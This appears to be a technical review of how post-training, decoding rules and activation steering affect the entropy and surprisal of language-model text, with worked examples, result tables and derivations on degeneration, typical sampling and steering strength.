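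Yang and colleagues think much of the effect comes from a few opening words. They generated answers with the base model Llama-3-70B, but a small post-trained model supplied a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Perhaps post-training mainly makes a model start with phrases such as "Sure", after which even a base model has fewer plausible ways to continue. If so, a steering vector that changes only the first few words of an answer could change the entropy of the rest.

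### Why entropy rises in some experiments and falls in others

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises. The results most likely differ because Yang and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens when sampling, and those tokens start the drift in the simple model above.

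To test why the branching factor falls, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor rose sharply at the replacement and then declined again. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own output, while post-training seems to set the level of the branching factor and make its early drop steeper.

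An experiment on temperature supports this reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts at several temperatures. As the continuations went on, entropy fell at low temperatures, rose at high ones and stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. Cao and colleagues would predict a rise at 1 as well, but a slow rise would be hard to detect with only 20 continuations per temperature.

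Response length also complicates the comparison. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, calculated the correlation between a response's length and its entropy per token, across many responses to the same prompt. In base models, the correlation was often negative, meaning that longer responses were more predictable per token. Fine-tuning mostly moved the correlation in the positive direction, even where it reduced overall entropy. Fine-tuned models also tend to write longer responses, so a comparison of average entropy can mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of length. Steering that makes answers longer or shorter would cause the same problem.

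### Comparing the finished texts

Most of these measurements use a model's own probabilities. Comparisons that score finished texts without those probabilities also tend to find model text more predictable than human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that surprisal was lower on average and varied less in AI essays than in human essays. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), average surprisal was 6.51% lower in model text than in comparable human text. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that model text becomes easier to compress as documents get longer, while human text does not.

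But the newest models are less predictable than human writers by at least one measure. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word sequences than human writers did in comparable texts. Clark and colleagues also used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording. The translated versions contained fewer rare sequences, so the same meaning could have been expressed in more ordinary wording.

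These findings are compatible because the measures use different amounts of context. Clark and colleagues used word-pair counts and a trigram model, which consider at most two words of context. A phrase can be rare in English and still be easy to predict from the rest of the conversation. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* found rarer words but lower surprisal in context. In the Olmo family, Clark and colleagues found that the excess of rare sequences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. Post-training can evidently narrow the range of words a model is likely to choose while making its wording more unusual.

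How much generated text differs from human writing also depends on the model. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) compared long stories from four GPT models with Project Gutenberg texts of matching length by fitting curves to the growth of entropy over each text. The fitted values were about the same across the human samples but rose with model size in the GPT stories.

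### Models given their own text

Post-trained models can have much lower entropy on their own responses than on other text. G. and Lindsey measured the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at each position and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These medians are equivalent to 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

The chat text in this comparison is the model's own, has the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, and differs from web text in subject and style. To separate these influences, G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 questions from five post-trained models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. They then ran each model on all the answers, without generating new text, and computed its next-token entropy at every position. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which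 can't be because one model writes more predictably than the rest.

Llama's entropy was also lower when the same answers appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's turn or with no chat formatting. The base version of Llama showed almost no preference for its own family's text, and formatting had only a modest effect on this model.

The advantage for a model's own text was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the other two formats, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased it.

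G. and Lindsey also told the models to answer as characters such as a pirate or a scientist. A model still had lower entropy on its own pirate text than on another model's. When they varied the character within Llama, entropy was lower if the character in the current prompt matched the one that had written the text, and lowest if both were the default assistant.

This is another reason for steering experiments to score text with a third model instead of the unsteered one. The unsteered model gives its own answers unusually low scores because it wrote them. Steered answers come from a different distribution, so, like another model's answers, they may score higher even if they are just as well written. The pirate results also suggest that steering a model away from its default character could raise entropy somewhat without harming the text.

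### From surprisal to entropy, and a steering test

Part of the explanation may be that surprising tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. To test this, G. and Lindsey fixed a context, appended one possible next token and measured how the entropy changed. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most probable to much less probable ones. If H is the entropy before the token, S the token's surprisal and H′ the entropy afterwards, the results roughly followed

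(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The first term on the right depends on how much more surprising the token was than the model's distribution implied. Its coefficient a was similar for the base and post-trained models on web text and for the post-trained model in chat. The constant β was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in chat.

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.1 and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with a surprisal of 3 nats would raise the entropy by 20% if β were zero. If β were −0.3, as it might be in chat, the entropy would fall by 10% despite the surprising token.

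The equation fits the temperature results. At temperature 1, the average surprisal (S) of sampled tokens equals the entropy (H), so with β near zero, entropy should not change on average. Low-temperature sampling favours probable tokens, so S is usually below H and entropy declines. In chat, the negative β means entropy should fall even at temperature 1.

G. and Lindsey then steered the model to test whether its internal activations cause this effect. They grouped activations by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged each group. They then steered toward each average by half its distance from the overall mean, in layers 0 to 39 of the model's 80. Steering toward the high-surprisal averages raised next-token entropy, and steering toward the low-surprisal ones lowered it.

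Steering toward averages for entropy itself changed the model's next-token entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text, across groups whose entropy ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. This steering was three times as large relative to the distance from the mean, but it covered only layers 4 to 20, which may explain some of the contrast.

This is direct evidence that steering can raise or lower a model's entropy, and that the effect depends heavily on the vector's direction. It doesn't establish whether an ordinary steering vector, such as one for honesty, has any component along the surprisal direction. G. and Lindsey measured only the next-token distribution in fixed contexts, ten for each level of starting entropy. They did not generate steered text or judge its quality, so the experiment can't show whether a change in entropy harms the writing.

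### Controls for a steering study

Comparing steered and unsteered text from the same model at the same stage of training isolates the effect of steering. A base model is a poor control for a steered assistant because post-training alone can change the branching factor more than many steering vectors might. The experimenter should use the same chat formatting for both versions and measure only the assistant's turns.

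The steered and unsteered models also need the same prompts. Prompts affect entropy partly by setting up a particular answer. For example, G. and Lindsey asked Llama to "think of a food" and started its answer with words about haggis. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the question itself was about haggis. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figure, abstract and discussion all support this result.) Steering toward an unexpected topic might have a similar effect. A useful extra control would be the unsteered model prompted to show the same behaviour, such as talking like a pirate. If the prompted and steered versions show the same rise in entropy, the behaviour probably explains it better than any damage from steering.

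Temperature and truncation have to match because they can reverse the direction of drift. They may also hide differences between models. With a temperature of 0.6 and the same 90% cut-off, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.31 for base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version on science and mathematics questions. The task may partly explain why these values are so close, but a steering study that used only such settings could miss a real effect.

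The simplest way to handle differences in length is to compare the two versions token by token over the positions that both reach. Cutting every response to its first few dozen tokens would make lengths equal, but it would miss slow drift, which Cao and colleagues followed for up to 1,024 tokens. Reporting the length of the full responses would also help, because steering may change when a model stops.

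The question about steadiness still requires a comparison with human text, while a comparison with unsteered text shows what steering changed. Suppose that, under one outside scoring model, human stories average 2.5 nats per token, an unsteered assistant's stories average 1.5, and its steered stories average 2. Steering has moved the average toward the human one. The stories could have become more varied, or a few incoherent passages could have pulled the average up.

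## Decoding experiments on entropy, typicality and degeneration

A decoding rule picks each token from the probabilities a model computes. Changing the rule changes the text without intervening on the model's activations, so decoding experiments can test whether text with an abnormal information profile is also bad. Researchers call the collapse of generated text into repetition, blandness or incoherence "degeneration". Most of the experiments use GPT-2 and models of a similar age, which degenerate easily.

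### Loops and incoherence

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages under different decoding rules. For each rule, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and scored them with the same model. Besides greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, they tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most probable ones, and top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens. In the table, a loop means the passage ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

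| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

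Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing and often looped. One beam-search passage repeats the name of a Mexican university until it reaches the length limit. Unrestricted sampling rarely looped, but its text was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. One sampled passage about stranded whales describes a migration of nonexistent "umidauda".

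Holtzman and colleagues blame the incoherence on tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. After sampling a few of them, the model has difficulty returning to coherent text because the context has become so unusual. Nucleus sampling removes these tokens. Finlayson and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of occurring in real text.

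HUSE measures how hard it is to tell model text from human text using readers' judgments and the model's probabilities. Text with abnormal perplexity can therefore score badly even if readers like it, so the HUSE scores aren't independent evidence that human-like perplexity makes text good.

### Why loops reinforce themselves

After "I love oranges. I love", a model gives "oranges" a higher probability than it did the first time, because the same words have already led to "oranges" once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by feeding a 750-million-parameter model sentences repeated up to 100 times. On the first repeat, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than in the original sentence. Their probability kept rising with further repeats until it levelled off. Even strings of random tokens showed the effect, but the probability rose faster and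 higher for sentences that were probable to begin with.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and the model repeats each one with probability p. The chance of repeating the whole sentence is about 1 in 1,000 if p is 0.5, 35% if p is 0.9, and 90% if p is 0.99. Across these values of p, the surprisal of each repeated token falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits and then to 0.014 bits.

Greedy decoding makes loops more likely because it produces probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly, and because it always picks the repeated token once that token ranks first. Sampling sometimes picks another token and breaks the loop. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured self-reinforcement during ordinary generation and found it strong under greedy decoding and weaker under sampling.

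Newer models have the same tendency. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports it at every model size tested, and a single repeated token was enough to trigger it. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), inserting the word "purple" into a conversation made two speech models say it over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions produced more repeats. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a reasoning model's next-token distribution looks fairly normal when a loop begins and becomes more concentrated as the text repeats. A monitor that flags low entropy would therefore tend to detect a loop late.

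Loops also don't mean a model predicts human text badly. Xu and colleagues trained their model to lower the probability of a sentence each time it recurred, which greatly reduced repetition without worsening perplexity.

### Holding surprisal at a target

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, came close to testing a constant information rate directly. Their algorithm aims for a chosen average surprisal τ:

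1. Set a limit μ on surprisal, starting at 2τ.
2. Estimate how quickly token probabilities fall with rank, and use this estimate and μ to decide how many of the top tokens to keep.
3. Sample one of those tokens and compute its surprisal.
4. Lower μ if the surprisal was above τ, and raise it if the surprisal was below.

The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. When k or p was fixed at a low value, the text became repetitive and its surprisal fell as it got longer. Basu and colleagues call this the boredom trap. At high values, the text became incoherent and its surprisal rose, which they call the confusion trap. Mirostat avoided both traps over a wide range of targets.

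In 200-token passages, the amount of repetition depended on average surprisal and hardly at all on the sampling rule or temperature. Single-word repetition fell almost linearly as surprisal rose, while longer repeated sequences nearly vanished above about 3 bits per token. Part of this relationship is automatic, since repeating a phrase lowers its surprisal. But the results show that a sampling rule can prevent loops by keeping surprisal up, at least in a small model.

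### The probability–quality paradox

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 continuations with a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, so the most probable continuations were not the best rated. In one set of examples, all continuing a complaint about a phone menu, the continuation with a log probability of −229 is a string of broken names, the one at −86 is reasonable, and the one at −23 copies the prompt. For continuations of 30 tokens, the length used in the study's main experiment, those values are about 7.6, 2.9 and 0.8 nats per token.

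Zhang and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, less than 0.5% of samples had log probabilities above the point where quality starts to fall. This drop in quality arises mainly when decoding is designed to select high-probability text.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation they call the expected information hypothesis. If y is a whole text and q is the model's distribution over texts, the information in y is

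I(y) = −log q(y)

The hypothesis is that text seems human-like when its information content I(y) is close to the entropy of q, which is the average of I(y) over texts sampled from q. Text with much more information is hard to process, and text with much less is dull.

The researchers generated stories and news summaries with several decoding rules and collected ratings of more than 3,000 texts. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples. The information content of the human-written texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around that entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to contain much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than the others. Highly rated texts also fell within this range more often than the model's random samples.

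The evidence is better for the lower limit than for the upper one, since most of the badly rated texts had too little information. It is also correlational, and text with a normal total can still be bad. *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced the MAUVE score, demonstrates this with a decoder that picks the first 15% of tokens completely at random, then chooses the rest to keep the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The final perplexity differed from the human value by only 0.05, but the text had a MAUVE score of 0.06, compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

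### Locally typical sampling

An average can hide bad tokens because an absurd word and a few predictable ones cancel out. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, therefore apply a similar idea to every token. For sequences of T tokens, they define the locally typical set as

{ y₁ … y_T : |s(yₜ) − Hₜ| < ε for every t }

Here s(yₜ) is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the next-token entropy at that position, and ε is the largest gap allowed between the two. Each token's surprisal should be close to its expected value under the model.

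Meister and colleagues took inspiration from uniform information density, but their criterion doesn't require constant surprisal and lets information rise and fall with the context. Suppose a text's next-token entropy is 0.1 bits at one position and 4 bits at the next. Surprisals of 0.1 and 4 bits would match the entropy exactly despite being uneven, while a constant surprisal of 2 bits would miss it by about 2 bits at each position.

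The sampling rule works as follows:

1. Compute the next-token distribution and its entropy H.
2. For each token, compute the gap |s − H|.
3. Sort the tokens from the smallest gap to the largest.
4. Keep tokens from the top of the list until their total probability reaches a threshold τ (a different quantity from Mirostat's target).
5. Rescale the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1, and sample one.

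Suppose a model has written "The bird landed on the" and has only five options for what comes next, with invented probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and 1/16. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + 1/16·4 + 1/16·4 = 1.875 bits.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Gap from entropy (bits) | Order | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 1/4 | 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| branch | 1/2 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.75 |
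| fence | 1/8 | 3 | 1.125 | 3 | 0.875 |
| lake | 1/16 | 4 | 2.125 | 4 | 0.9375 |
| piano | 1/16 | 4 | 2.125 | 5 | 1 |

With τ = 0.8, the rule keeps "roof", "branch" and "fence" and rescales their probabilities to 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 would keep the same three. With τ = 0.2, the rule keeps only "roof" and excludes "branch", the most probable token, because it is too predictable. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.2 would keep only "branch".

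Meister and colleagues tested the rule on news summaries and on stories from a GPT-2 Large model they fine-tuned on data from a writing forum. For each rule, five crowdworkers rated each of 200 texts from 1 to 5. The table gives the story results. The repetition score is computed over the previous 16, 32 and 128 tokens, and a lower score means less repetition.

| Source of stories | Average human rating | Repetition | MAUVE |
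|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.12 | 0.28 | – |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Mirostat | 4.12 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The ratings are practically tied, since each has a standard error of 0.02. On summaries, the differences are also small, with beam search at 4.35, locally typical sampling at 4.32 and human writers at 4.31. Locally typical sampling has a clearer advantage in robustness, because most values of τ kept repetition near the human level, while many values of k and p led to repetitive stories. That makes it convenient, but the ratings give little reason to think typical text is better.

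Meister and colleagues also measured the gap between surprisal and entropy in human text for three tasks and found that it clustered tightly around zero. The tight clustering is more informative than the average gap of zero, which is weak support for their hypothesis because a model that matched human writing exactly would produce it automatically.

### The stable entropy hypothesis

Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, compare the entropy of generated text with a range measured on human text. They build the range in four steps:

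1. Run the model over many human texts and record its next-token entropy at each position.
2. Smooth each curve by averaging over the last few positions, since single tokens cause sharp jumps.
3. Average the smoothed curves to get a baseline for each position.
4. Mark a zone of 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the baseline, which covers about 87% of the human values.

The hypothesis is that a decoding rule produces better, more coherent and less repetitive text if its smoothed entropy mostly stays inside this zone. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, the zone is about 2 nats wide.

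Arora and colleagues describe the baseline as nearly flat after the first few tokens, but its slope depends on the model. The lines they fitted on Wikipedia text have slopes of −0.0028 for GPT-2 XL and −0.013 for OPT. If these are in nats per token, as seems likely, the baselines fall by about 0.4 and 1.7 nats over 128 tokens. The second drop is large compared with the width of GPT-2 XL's zone. The method still works when the baseline slopes, because the zone follows the baseline at each position.

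They then had GPT-2 XL continue Wikipedia paragraphs for up to 128 tokens. Entropy fell almost continuously under greedy decoding and beam search, mostly stayed in the zone under well-tuned sampling, and rose steadily at a temperature of 1.5.

| Source of text | Below the zone | Above the zone | Repeated three-word sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.4 | 1.00 |
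| Greedy decoding | 39.1% | 5.6% | 45.3 | 0.11 |
| Beam search | 58.1% | 0.4% | 48.1 | 0.14 |
| Beam search, repeats blocked | 15.5% | 1.4% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 2.0% | 38.3% | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 5.4% | 7.4% | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Across many settings of the sampling rules, the share of steps outside the zone correlated negatively with MAUVE (−0.92). The share of steps below the zone correlated with repetition (0.96). The share above it correlated negatively (−0.93) with the number of content words the output had in common with the human continuation, a rough measure of staying on topic.

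These correlations are strong, but they compare decoding settings, not individual texts. The settings also include temperatures as low as 0.001 and as high as 3, where almost any measure would detect a problem. At less extreme settings, the relationship is weaker. Beam search with repeats blocked and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 both leave the zone about 17% of the time, but beam search has a MAUVE score of 0.48 and nucleus sampling has a score of 0.59.

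Entropy also does not always drop under beam search. When the model summarised articles or translated sentences, only 8% to 15% of beam search steps fell below the zone, and beam search performed well. The input constrains the output more in these tasks, so the most likely output can also be a good one.

### Entropy-aware decoding

Arora and colleagues based a decoding algorithm on the zone. It decodes greedily by default but samples the next token if entropy rises above the zone. If entropy stays below the zone for five steps in a row, the algorithm goes back five steps and tries the next most probable token there.

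On Wikipedia continuations, this rule took the most probable token almost 60% of the time. When the sampling steps used locally typical sampling, MAUVE was 0.69, close to the 0.70 for locally typical sampling alone. Word overlap with the human continuation rose from 0.076 to 0.090, but repetition also rose. In small human comparisons, evaluators preferred entropy-aware decoding to locally typical sampling 57% of the time and to top-k sampling 64% of the time.

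When the rule kept only its backtracking for low entropy, MAUVE was 0.23, compared with 0.11 for greedy decoding, and the text remained very repetitive. When it kept only its sampling for high entropy, MAUVE was 0.65. Most of the gain therefore came from adding randomness when entropy was high. These results don't rule out low entropy as a cause of bad text, because backtracking alone still left entropy outside the zone 31% of the time.

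### Later tests of typicality and stable entropy

No one appears to have directly tried to replicate the stable entropy result. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) uses the hypothesis to motivate another decoding method but does not independently test it. The MAUVE results of Cao and colleagues indirectly support the hypothesis, though their fluent memorised passages are an exception.

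Locally typical sampling with τ = 0.2 had the lowest MAUVE score of all the decoding rules in Meister and colleagues' story experiment, but the highest in Arora and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The two experiments used different models and kinds of text, so the best setting probably depends on both.

Arora and colleagues also have a more basic objection to local typicality, which is that it counts loops as typical. Entropy and surprisal both fall toward zero in a loop, so the gap between them stays small. Their own zone avoids this because its baseline comes from human text and does not fall when the generated text degenerates.

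Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a related result for average surprisal. For a long text of N tokens sampled from a model,

(1/N) Σₜ s(yₜ) − (1/N) Σₜ Hₜ → 0 as N grows

with probability approaching 1. At each step, the expected surprisal equals the entropy, so the deviations tend to cancel out over a long text. The proof assumes only that surprisal has an upper limit, and it makes no assumption about quality. Some of the long texts that Mudireddy and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B were ungrammatical or repetitive, yet their average surprisal still matched their average entropy.

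Human text can fail the same test. When Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score an article from *Harper's Magazine*, average surprisal was several standard deviations above average entropy. This is weaker evidence against typicality in human writing than it sounds, because the standard deviation shrinks as a text gets longer, so even a small gap can be many standard deviations wide. They also computed entropy from only about 100 top tokens at each step, which makes it too low. Still, the result shows that using a small gap to identify good writing can lead to errors in both directions, accepting bad writing and rejecting good writing.

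### From decoding to steering

The finding most applicable to steering is that an unsteered model assigns low surprisal to repetitive loops and high surprisal to nonsense. The model scores only the finished text, so this should hold whether a decoding rule or a steering vector caused the damage. Steering can also raise surprisal when it succeeds in producing unusual text, a complication that mostly doesn't arise in decoding experiments aimed at ordinary writing.

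Decoding experiments also leave the model's ranking of tokens unchanged. The top few tokens usually make sense, so a rule can often improve the text by choosing differently among them. Steering can change the ranking. If it swaps the probabilities of "branch" and "piano" in the example above, the entropy is still 1.875 bits and the set of gaps is the same, but the model now ranks "piano" as the most probable place for a bird to land. Neither nucleus sampling nor locally typical sampling can detect this swap. The guarantee of Finlayson and colleagues may also fail, since it covers errors from imperfect training and not errors that an experimenter adds later.

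A steered model is also a language model, so the theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues still applies to it. A monitor that only checked whether average surprisal matched the steered model's own entropy would therefore fail to detect even complete gibberish.

A zone like that of Arora and colleagues is more promising if it is built with the unsteered model. An experimenter could run that model over human texts to build the zone, then over steered text to measure how often the model's entropy leaves it. Building the zone with the steered model would be a mistake because the baseline could change with α. None of the decoding experiments tested this procedure on steered text.

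Because repetition reinforces itself, steering could cause sudden failures as well as gradual ones. A vector that makes one phrase slightly more probable might have little effect until the phrase recurs, after which the repetition would sustain itself. Greedy decoding would make this more likely, but it can also cause loops without steering. An experiment that uses greedy decoding therefore needs to measure how often the model loops at α = 0 before attributing loops to the vector.

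## What theory predicts for a steered next-token distribution

Steering changes the probabilities a model gives to the next token. For any one context, a short derivation gives the exact effect on surprisal.

### Surprisal as entropy plus divergence

Let p be the unsteered model's next-token distribution in some context, and q the steered model's distribution in the same context. If we sample a token from q and score it with p, its expected surprisal is

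−Σₓ q(x) log p(x) = −Σₓ q(x) log q(x) + Σₓ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The average surprisal of steered text under the unsteered model is the steered model's entropy plus the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one. This follows from adding and subtracting log q(x).

In the toy model, the unsteered probabilities after "Birds can" are fly 1/2, sing 1/4, swim 1/8 and dive 1/8, so the four words have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The table shows the effects that several kinds of steering would have, in bits.

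| Steered probabilities (fly, sing, swim, dive) | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| "Fly" every time | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Sing" every time | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All four equally likely | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1/4, 3/4, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| Toward water: 1/8, 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 2.625 |

A model that can only write "fly" and a model that can only write "sing" have collapsed equally, but surprisal falls in the first case and rises in the second. In the fifth row, the model has lost two of its four options, yet its average surprisal is unchanged. The model steered toward water has the highest surprisal, even though it still has as much variety as before and writes good sentences.

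Average surprisal can stay the same even when the steered model's entropy collapses, because a rise in divergence can offset the fall in entropy. An experimenter who also records the entropy can subtract it from the average surprisal to get the divergence.

### From one token to a whole text

The identity holds at every position, given whatever the steered model has written so far. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the corresponding rule for whole texts, which says that the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

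KL(steered texts‖unsteered texts) = Σₜ E[KL(qₜ‖pₜ)]

The expectation E is over openings that the steered model writes. Adding the steered entropies, averaged over the same openings, gives the expected surprisal of the whole text. This assumes plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, each token choice has zero entropy, so all the surprisal is divergence.

Those openings matter because each token changes the context for the next. Improbable tokens tend to raise later entropy, as G. and Lindsey found. Loops reduce both parts of the surprisal because the unsteered model soon assigns the repetition a high probability too. The later tokens therefore give almost no evidence of steering, even though it may have started the loop.

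Surprisal can also fall because steering works. For the selective methods in Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiment, surprisal under the unsteered model was lowest near the best steering strength.

### A simplified model of steering strength

The identity doesn't say how q changes as the steering strength α grows. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work this out for a language model simple enough to solve exactly. They make four main assumptions:

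- The vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one of them.
- A token has one of two probabilities, a higher one after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all others.
- The model stores one vector per context and converts it directly into scores for the tokens, without further layers or normalisation.
- Training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly.

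The steering vector is the usual difference of means, between contexts that express the target concept and contexts that don't. Adding α times this vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1:

q(x) = p(x) exp(αM(x)) / Σᵧ p(y) exp(αM(y))

M(x) is the average log probability of x after the first set of contexts minus its average after the second. M(x) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all other tokens.

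Suppose the target concept is water, and M is −1 for "fly", 0 for "sing", 1 for "dive" and 2 for "swim". These values are invented, and the calculation uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers simple.

| α | fly | sing | dive | swim | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Surprisal under the unsteered model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
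| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 2.60 | 2.99 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α increases, the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling. "Dive", for example, belongs to the target concept but gains probability only at first, then loses it to "swim". Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, and the concept's total probability always grows.

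This suggests a useful middle range of steering strengths, where words related to the concept are more likely but several next words are still plausible. The peaks move with the context, so a strength that works for one prompt may be too high for another.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't derive the effect on entropy, but it follows from their formula. Differentiating with respect to α, with s(x) for the surprisal of x under the unsteered model and all quantities in nats, gives

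change in surprisal = Cov(s, M)

change in KL divergence = α · Var(M)

change in entropy = Cov(s, M) − α · Var(M)

The covariance and variance are over tokens drawn from q. When α is close to zero, the variance term is negligible, so entropy and surprisal move together. Both rise if steering favours tokens that were improbable under the unsteered model, and fall if it favours likely ones. As α grows, the variance term lowers entropy even while surprisal keeps rising, as in the table. Steering the toy model in the opposite direction, to α = −1, lowers entropy to 1.10 bits and surprisal to 1.33 bits.

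Even in this simple model, steering can raise or lower entropy, depending on the prompt and on what the steering vector promotes.

### The cost on ordinary text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also ask how well the steered model predicts the training data. This reverses the roles in the identity, since the text now comes from p and the scores from q. The expected surprisal is H(p) + KL(p‖q), and near α = 0 its increase is about

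½ α² Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the share of the data with context j and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the unsteered distribution in that context. The curve is U-shaped around zero, so doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the cost.

There is no linear term in α because the unsteered model is assumed to be a perfect predictor, so a change in either direction makes it worse. Under their assumptions, Taimeskhanov and colleagues are right that steering necessarily degrades global performance. But real models are imperfect predictors, and steering can improve their predictions on some texts, as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector did on wedding-related documents. The theorem also covers only the prediction of existing text, not the quality of what the steered model writes.

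### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including evil, joy, sycophancy and mathematics.

The plots for each prompt show the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. As predicted, most of them rose in probability and then fell, and a few kept rising. However, the theorem covers nearly the whole vocabulary, and these eight were chosen for their high probability under strong steering. Steering early layers often produced dominant tokens that had little to do with the concept. The dominant tokens generally had the most extreme values of M only with steering at the final layer, which makes sense because steering there is closest to the simplified model.

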